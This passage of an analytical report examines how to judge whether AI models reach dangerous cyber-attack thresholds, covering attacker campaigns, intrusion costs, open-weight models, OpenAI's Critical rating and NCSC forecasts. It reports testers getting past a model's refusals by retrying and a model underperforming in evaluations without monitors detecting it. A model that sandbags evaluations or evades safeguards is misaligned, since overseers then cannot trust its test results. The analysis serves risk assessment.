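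Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a single attack path with small changes for each company. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. It used a lead agent to divide the work among many other agents running in parallel.

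A lead agent that hands out jobs coordinates only the labour, and Anthropic's account contains no evidence that it chose organisations for the combined effect of attacking them. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos, so these cases don't show what the strongest models could do.

In late September 2026, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's NCSC, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

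The attackers use what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software that directs AI agents through an attack. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) names Artex as the most prominent, reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks made attackers faster and more thorough, at a low cost. Some attacks caused downtime, while others left the attackers with a foothold for later use, according to Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (2026).

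We would expect to see this if AI had made attacks easier to repeat. Part of the rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising AI-driven attacks, but the NCSC's description of the method closely matches Anthropic's cases.

The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier. Noise is a much bigger problem for an attacker who needs to get into five particular utilities than for an extortion gang, which can give up on any company that notices the intrusion.

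### The cost and damage of 1,000 intrusions

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, attacking 1,000 networks would cost $168,000. One copy attacking them one at a time would need about 21 months, but 1,000 copies working in parallel could finish most of them within a day.

To cause total damage *D* by attacking *N* networks and breaching a share *p* of them, a campaign must cause an average loss of *D* / (*N* × *p*) at each breached network. The table gives this average for 1,000 attacked networks.

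| Networks that fall | Average loss needed for $1 billion | Average loss needed for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 100, or one in ten | $10 million | $1 billion |

The one-in-ten row roughly matches the 2025 espionage campaign, where three successes out of 30 targets would be a rate of one in ten and five would be one in six.

Repetition alone might be enough to cause $1 billion of damage. A large company could easily lose $10 million if its computers were down for a week or two, so an attacker would need to disrupt 100 such companies.

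Reaching $100 billion by repetition is far less plausible. The attacker would need 1,000 victims to lose an average of $100 million each, a third of what Maersk expected to lose to NotPetya. If the attacker compromised only one network in ten, the average loss would have to be $1 billion, about 40% of what the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the whole United Kingdom. Few companies are important enough to cause losses that large, so the attacker would have to pick organisations that many others depend on, or ones whose failures compound, rather than add ordinary victims.

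The model's price matters little here. Even if each attempt cost 100 times as much, the total would be $16.8 million, less than 2% of $1 billion. The share of networks compromised and the loss at each one matter far more, but Zero Energy does not directly estimate either.

### Why the laboratory price doesn't carry over

A real intrusion could cost more than $168, because on Zero Energy the models had a head start and faced no security team or safeguards.

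The $168 figure is a median, but the cost of 1,000 attempts depends on the mean, which a few very long runs could push well above the median. Every GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy succeeded, so the figure also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a real attacker would have to pay. If one attempt in ten works, each success costs at least $1,680, and a model that is stuck may use more computing before it gives up than one that finds a way in.

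A campaign on this scale is also easier to notice than a single intrusion. Anthropic detected the 2025 operation because it went on for so long, and banned the accounts as it found them. Victims can also warn each other. If the first ten companies publish details of the method, the other 990 have a chance to block it, so the success rate may fall as the campaign goes on. Attackers could avoid some of this by attacking every target on the same day, but then they could not learn from early failures.

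Some attackers pay less than an attack costs in the laboratory. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Using stolen keys also made the attack look like the legitimate customer's activity. Many real networks are also easier to enter than Zero Energy.

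The true price could therefore be well above or below $168. To improve the estimate, an assessor should focus mainly on measuring the success rate, because the damage depends directly on it. This means testing a model against many different networks with defenders.

### Shared software and shared suppliers

The table also leaves out connections between the targets. Real organisations share software, cloud services and contractors, so one break-in can give an attacker access to many networks.

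Connections of this kind can make extreme results much more likely without changing the average. If an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of compromising each of 1,000 networks, the number compromised will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If all 1,000 instead depend on one supplier, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of compromising it and reaching all of them, the average is still 100, but the attacker compromises either none or all 1,000. At $10 million of damage per network, the separate attacks would almost certainly cause about $1 billion of damage, while the attack on the supplier would cause $10 billion one time in ten and none otherwise.

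That difference matters for thresholds based on severe harm. An assessor who multiplies average loss by average success rate would score both attacks the same, although only the attack on the supplier has any real chance of causing $10 billion of damage.

NotPetya is a precedent for reaching many targets through one supplier, since it reached its first victims through a supplier's update. More recently, according to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate case, an attacker used Claude in a breach of another software provider and took data from thousands of its customers.

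In these cases, the attackers stole data. Stopping 200 companies from operating would be harder, because the attackers would have to get from the supplier into each customer's own systems and then disrupt them. But the cases show that AI-assisted attackers already look for suppliers that give them access to many victims.

Like a shared supplier, a zero-day in popular software can expose many organisations at once, because everyone who runs the software has the same flaw. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in widely deployed software and mobile systems. An exploit test therefore gives some evidence about scale as well as single intrusions, and the number of organisations that use the flawed product is worth recording beside the score. Shared software can also help defenders, because a single fix from the maker protects every customer who installs it against that flaw.

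### Open-weight models

Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the 2025 campaign because the attackers used Claude through its service. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer could not notice or stop 1,000 simultaneous attacks that used it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models trailed the best closed models in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the most capable closed models released four months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

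Open-weight models were also cheaper. The figures below are for runs of 100 million tokens on a range, at the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | About $85,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | About $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $1.19 | About $1,190 |

Cheap models are not much use if their runs fail completely, but one that stops partway can still leave people with many footholds to continue from. The NCSC has seen agents provide such footholds. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the frontier. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to ready-made frameworks combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

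Safeguards barely slowed AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. Anyone with a model's parameters can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap of four to seven months held, an equally capable open-weight model would appear, as a rough guess, between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also found in a joint assessment that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading US closed models.

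An assessor who relies on a developer's monitoring to prevent large campaigns should note that this protection may be temporary. A model that can take over only one weak network at a time becomes more worrying when anyone can run 1,000 copies of it in private.

### A test with linked organisations

The Last Ones and Zero Energy each simulate one company. The networks Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used included one that combined a healthcare provider with a government agency, but the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over, not the combined harm to the two organisations. Other teams may have built tests with several linked organisations, and developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Assessors should ask about these tests before concluding that nobody has measured how well a model coordinates across targets.

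A suitable test could simulate a region with 12 fictional organisations. These might be five water utilities, two electricity distributors, a hospital, a telephone company, a supplier of treatment chemicals, a maintenance contractor, and a software company whose remote-access program half of the others use. Some of the utilities could cover for each other in an emergency. The model would have to learn about these links from material a real attacker could find, such as annual reports, job adverts and council minutes.

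The model should have enough compute for only about four serious attempts, so it has to choose among the targets. There should be a deadline, and organisations that detect an intrusion should warn the others. Without these limits, a model could attack every target, and the test would measure repetition again.

The score should be the combined effect, for instance the number of people without water or power during one chosen week, multiplied by the hours they go without. Engineers would build the simulation that calculates this score and prevent the model from accessing it. Counting compromised networks would give four unconnected offices the same score as the two towns with the pipe and both of their electricity distributors.

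Testers can measure planning separately from hacking by asking the model to name four organisations out of 12 and assuming that it gets into all of them. There are only 495 possible choices, so a computer can work out the harm from each. The model's score would be (*M* − *A*) / (*W* − *A*), where *M* is the harm from its choice, *A* is the average harm over all 495 choices and *W* is the harm from the most harmful choice. If the average choice cuts off 20,000 people, the worst cuts off 100,000 and the model's cuts off 80,000, the model scores 0.75. A model that chooses at random would score about zero.

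Testers can repeat this version on hundreds of invented regions because it takes few resources. They should also give it to people with some knowledge of the industry. If those people can match the model's results in an afternoon, the model's planning adds little for any attacker who can recruit someone like them.

The full version would then test whether the plan works when the model carries it out on the networks. One of the four intrusions will probably fail, and the model must then try again, choose another target or go ahead with three. To test timing, evaluators could give the model footholds on different days, have staff change passwords in between, and count only outages that overlap. They could also compare one agent with a team of copies that has the same total compute, because copies that don't share what they learn may waste effort or alert defenders at a target where another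 copy has undetected access.

At Zero Energy's price, attacking all 12 organisations would cost about $2,000 per run, so most of the expense would be building them. AISI and its partners took five months to build one company. Testers could save time by designing three or four networks and varying the software, passwords and mistakes in each copy. The 12 shouldn't be identical, because a model that had broken into one could then use the same method on the other 11.

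## Judging whether a threshold has been reached

Developers have to judge a new model with the tests they already have, often within weeks, so they can't wait for someone to build a simulated region of 12 linked organisations. OpenAI published an unusually full account of its conclusion that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold. Nearly all the evidence in that account concerns finding and exploiting software flaws.

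### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. Without waiting for the remaining tests, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

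On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm designation of Critical. It released Astra two days after that, having separately judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. This second judgement depends on different evidence, and the release didn't reverse the first judgement, about what Astra could do.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released. OpenAI had dropped its older capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because the best models' scores were too high to be informative, and had added harder exploit tests. In one of these, Sandbox Bench, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. All but one of the vulnerabilities in the test were zero-days.

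OpenAI also gave the working times that its announcement two days earlier had left out. Astra could direct up to 64 helper agents, and the human experts watching it could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for the browser, but the experts then found that the browser build it had targeted lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release. It succeeded on the operating system within 12 hours.

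A model has to meet only one branch of the Critical threshold, and this evidence fits the first branch well. The flaws were new, the targets included hardened products, and nobody guided the model. An assessor could still dispute whether the evidence satisfies "many" and "critical systems", and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. There was less evidence at the time for the second branch, running whole attacks from a broad goal. It consisted mainly of Irregular's long scenarios, since the Zero Energy results came later.

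OpenAI publishes an "indicative threshold" for each of its biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It publishes no such thresholds for its cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision on Astra was or what scores would have left it at High.

### What the published tests leave out

No test in the system card measures deaths, dollars or lost services, so none tests the harm definition directly. OpenAI does consider large-scale harm when it plans safeguards. In that part of the card, it says it assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level" and lists three catastrophic scenarios, which the table compares with the published tests.

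| OpenAI's scenario | What the published tests cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit that lets malware spread by itself through a widely used system | Finding and exploiting new flaws in widely used software | Whether the malware would spread reliably through unfamiliar networks |
| Disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure | Breaking in, and working out how firmware operates without its source code | Controllers, physical processes, repairs by staff and attacks on several sites |
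| A major intrusion into international financial systems, costing billions of dollars | Exploits, and long attacks in simulated environments | Real payment systems and the controls that might stop or reverse the losses |

The evidence is closest to the first scenario, because a good exploit for popular software is a large part of what an attack like NotPetya needs. For industrial systems, the evidence covers only the early stages of an attack.

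The card describes no cyber test that involves industrial controllers or requires a model to choose among several organisations or time attacks on them. The 64 helper agents worked on one product at a time, so their work isn't evidence of coordination across several targets. OpenAI may have run other tests privately. It keeps a longer internal report on safeguards and withholds parts of it because they could help attackers.

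For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, write reliable exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. The last relates to persistence, but the list omits understanding a physical process and choosing targets whose failures make each other worse, even though one of the three scenarios is about industrial equipment.

### The case for relying on intrusion tests

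OpenAI's use of exploit tests is defensible, partly because they provide early warning and safeguards take time to prepare. In the weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, isolated its training systems, set up new monitoring and trained Astra to refuse more attacks. It could start this work as soon as the exploit scores jumped, when a good test of whether a model could cause a regional water outage would still have been in development.

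Exploit tests are also easy to repeat, because a program can check whether an exploit works. By 22 September, OpenAI had run its automated cyber tests on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Tests on real industrial controllers are much slower, and few developers would repeat them for every model they release.

Human attackers can also supply skills that a model lacks. A group that includes a control engineer doesn't need a model that understands pumps. If the group's problem is getting into the utility, a model that is good only at intrusion could be enough.

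Finally, some attackers need only the intrusion. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover did more than $1 billion of damage through one company's IT.

### The case against

The main objection is that intrusion tests can overstate the risk of large harm. Most intrusions do little damage to anyone except the victim, and a model that makes intrusions easier may mostly lead to more intrusions of this kind. A developer who relies on a rating based on exploits could then heavily restrict a model that doesn't add to the risk of large harm.

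Those restrictions also hinder defenders, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with the special access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, completed 5% with standard safeguards, so most of the hindrance came with the High rating rather than with the step up to Critical.

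OpenAI's framework also has no cyber level above Critical. If a later model matches Astra's exploits and can also run a water plant, it will get the same rating as Astra. Reaching the threshold served as a warning once, but the rating won't change when models acquire the remaining skills needed for a campaign.

Intrusion tests may also miss models that help mainly with OT or planning. GPT-5.5, for example, completed no exploits in ExploitBench's standard set-up, but it was by far the best model on PLCBench's industrial controllers.

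These objections don't all carry the same weight. A developer that overstates the risk can relax its safeguards later, but one that misses a dangerous ability may publish a model it can't recall. High exploit scores are therefore a good reason to act, while low scores are a much weaker reason not to, particularly for a developer that releases open weights.

### Ruling in and ruling out

It is easier to show that a model has reached a capability threshold like Critical than to show that it hasn't. A few successful exploits against new flaws in hardened products, checked by experts, are nearly enough to show that a model has the ability. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or bad instructions. For this reason, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on a model's capability.

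A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it was able to underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they aren't evidence that Astra hid anything in its cyber tests, but they do make low scores less reassuring. Success is more reliable evidence than failure, because a model can't fake a working exploit for a flaw nobody knew about.

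In August, OpenAI took precautions before it had confirmed that its model had reached the threshold. This can be sensible because precautions can be worth taking even when it is uncertain whether they are needed. Suppose they cost *C* and would prevent an expected loss of *L* if the model is over the threshold. They are worth taking whenever the chance that it is over the threshold exceeds *C* / *L*. If the precautions cost $500 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, any chance above 5% is enough.

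OpenAI, for example, ruled out the Critical threshold for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and rated both models High. It did so mainly because GPT-6 Sol did no better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already rated High, and GPT-6 Luna did worse. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Luna (High) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in browser engines (SEC-Bench Pro) | 85.4% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
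| Exploiting runtimes, parsers and proxies (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Exploiting V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 31.5% | Not stated | 5.5% | 0% |

The 31.5% for Astra is lower than the 39.0% that the launch commentary gave for what seems to be the same set of flaws. The two figures may come from different scoring methods.

The decision looks clearer on some benchmarks than on others. Astra leads the other models by a wide margin on Sandbox Bench, but GPT-5.6 Sol comes within seven points of it on SEC-Bench Pro, even though the two have different ratings. SEC-Bench Pro measures finding flaws, while the other benchmarks measure exploiting them, so exploitation seems to set Astra apart.

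Comparing a new model with an older one is a reasonable shortcut. If the older model has been in use for months without severe harm and the new one is no better at anything relevant, it should be safe to treat the new one the same way. But OpenAI made this comparison with exploit tests, so it shows only that GPT-6 Sol is no better at exploits. The model could still be better than its predecessor at planning a campaign or understanding a chemical plant, which these tests don't measure.

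Ruling a harm scenario in is harder than ruling it out. An assessor needs evidence for every step to show that an attacker with a model could cut off five towns' water. A single step may be enough to rule the scenario out, provided that neither the model nor any available person can do it and there is no way around it. But a barrier that holds at one utility, as the password did in Monterrey, may fail at another, so an assessor who relies on a single barrier should spend most of the testing budget trying to get past it.

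### A worked example with probabilities

Some assessors estimate the chance of completing each step of an attack and multiply the estimates. Suppose an attack on one water utility has four steps: getting into the office network, reaching the control network, producing the physical effect, and staying unnoticed for long enough. The table gives invented figures for the chance of completing each step if the earlier ones have worked.

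| Attackers | Access | Control network | Physical effect | Unnoticed | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group with the model and no engineer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| The same group with an engineer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.108 |
| Engineers with no model and little hacking skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0024 |

The first group succeeds at about 2.7% of sites. Adding an engineer raises its chance to about 11%, four times as high, with the same model. If the group instead had a better model that scored perfectly on an intrusion test and got into the office network every time, its chance would rise only to 3%.

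If the engineers in the last row get the model, their chances rise 45-fold, to those in the second row. Yet the model's intrusion skills would add nothing for experienced hackers who could already manage 0.9 and 0.5 by themselves. The same test result can therefore mean a great deal of uplift or none, depending on who is attacking, which is the strongest reason to specify the attacker before interpreting a score.

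### Where multiplication misleads

The result depends on the assumption behind each number, and sites differ. Suppose half of all utilities are weak and half are strong. At weak sites, the chance of reaching the control network is 0.9 and the chance of staying unnoticed is 0.55. At strong sites, these chances are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, as in the first row of the table, but the attack works 8.9% of the time at weak sites and 0.09% at strong ones, which averages 4.5% instead of 2.7%. Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer because a utility that is careless about one thing tends to be careless about others. Attackers who can recognise the weak sites can raise their success rate further by targeting them.

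The error is much larger when the attacker must succeed at several sites at once. If the five utilities are independent, the first group's chance of succeeding at all five is 0.027⁵, or about one in 70 million. If they all use the same equipment and the same contractor, so that a method works everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 0.027, or one in 37. The actual chance would lie somewhere between these figures, and no test of a single site can narrow the range.

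An attacker who doesn't care which sites fail has much better odds. With a 0.027 chance of success at each of 100 independent sites, the first group would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. A government responsible for hundreds of utilities can therefore face a high risk of at least one successful attack even when the risk to each utility is low.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step also assumes that attackers get only one attempt per step, when they can often try again. With three independent attempts at a step that has a 0.5 chance of success, at least one will succeed 87.5% of the time, though each failure may alert the staff. Attackers also don't always have to stay hidden to the end. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the intruders were still in the network when staff began repairing the damage. Detection after an attack has begun may only shorten it, even if earlier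 detection could have ruined it.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same harm. If the control network proves too difficult, the attacker might destroy the billing and scheduling computers and hope the utility shuts itself down, as Colonial Pipeline did. An assessor should estimate each route separately and combine the estimates.

Lastly, small doubts about each step combine into a large doubt about the result. Halving the last three figures in the first row gives 0.0034. Raising them by half gives 0.091, 27 times as much, and few experts could say with confidence which set is nearer the truth. An answer like "0.027" therefore looks far more precise than it is. The calculation is more useful for showing which step matters most than for producing a final figure.

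### Quantitative risk models

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers still don't know how test performance translates into risk, or how much evidence in total should count as crossing a threshold. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to solve the first problem with models that are a more careful version of the multiplication above.

For each of their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI. They then estimate how each part of that risk would change if attackers had a model with given scores on Cybench and BountyBench. They connect the parts in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for one depend on the values of others. The network can represent a utility that is weak in several ways at once, provided that the diagram links those weaknesses. They sample from the network many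 times to produce a range of outcomes instead of one number.

Murray and colleagues present the main result as a proportionate increase in expected harm. They break it down into changes in how well attacks work, how many there are and which targets attackers pursue, and they identify the attack tactics where AI helps most. They also work out which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty, which may be the most useful part for an assessor because it shows which test to run next.

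A proportional increase in expected harm is harder to compare with a harm definition. If AI doubles the expected harm from an attack that now costs $20 million a year, the extra harm is far below any developer's threshold, but if the attack now costs $2 billion a year, the extra harm exceeds the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's legal document. The assessor therefore needs the absolute amounts, which depend on the estimate of risk without AI. Even then, a yearly average can't be compared directly with a limit that applies to one incident.

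The models also depend heavily on expert opinion, because nobody has observed enough AI-assisted attacks to measure the effects. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), defends this as a starting point, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants. It predicts that benchmarks and uplift studies will gradually replace some of the guesswork. The nuclear comparison is limited, because engineers have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail, and reactors, unlike attackers, don't change their behaviour to defeat safety systems.

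Murray and colleagues asked both language models and human experts for estimates and compared the results. The language models' estimates are easy to update when a new model comes out. But if the two groups agree, the reason may be that the language models learned from published opinions that the experts share. Agreement would be more convincing if both had also predicted something that researchers could later check, such as how often novices using a model complete a given attack.

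A developer could still gain a lot by publishing a model like this with its threshold decision. For Astra, it would have shown which steps OpenAI believed the exploit scores affected and by how much, so critics could have disputed a particular number instead of the whole judgement.

### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers an outside check on developers' judgements. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* describes the agency's assessments as combining classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, so they don't rest only on the tests developers choose to publish. But they aren't fully independent of those tests, since the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, has cited how good frontier models are at finding flaws.

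NCSC's November 2026 announcement, *Cyber chief*, warns in its headline that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports two forecasts behind such warnings. One is that attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. The other is that criminals or others will carry out a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure with AI-powered malware before 2028. The NCSC rates both as "highly likely", which British intelligence assessors use to mean a chance of roughly 80% to 90%.

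Neither forecast specifies sabotage. An attack on old infrastructure technology could be meant to stop a water supply, to spy or to extort money. Ransomware might stop a service, as at Colonial Pipeline, or only lock the billing system. The forecasts also don't specify how much damage the attacks would do, so a single intrusion at one utility could fulfil either.

Reports of the first forecast differ on both likelihood and scale. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as calling it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI in this way. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a British defence think tank's account of the same speech, uses "likely" and adds that the attacks would be "at scale". One successful attack would fulfil the forecast as ITPro quotes it, while "at scale" suggests many attacks,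 and only that version comes close to describing an infrastructure-scale campaign.

An event can be likely to happen somewhere even if it is unlikely at any one site. EconoTimes reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. If each of 200 such incidents had a 1% chance of being ransomware with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one in a year would be 87%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows that the NCSC's forecast could come true without AI having transformed most attacks.

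The forecasts are more informative about who will attack and how. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers China probably the best equipped for such operations. Most developers' thresholds focus on people with little skill, so they may not measure how much a model helps the attackers the NCSC considers most capable. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them operate at a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals.

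The NCSC also believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage, because they own their networks and can monitor and change them. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports the agency's warning that organisations will have to invest to benefit from it. In the worked example, this advantage would lower the attacker's chance of staying unnoticed, but mainly at utilities that have someone monitoring the network.

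OpenAI's Critical threshold fits poorly with the attacks the NCSC expects. The NCSC is worried about known flaws in old equipment, and Martin reports that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix. Exploiting such flaws doesn't require a model that can find zero-days in a hardened browser. A model rated High, or perhaps lower, could be enough, so rating a model below Critical doesn't show that it would be useless in these attacks.
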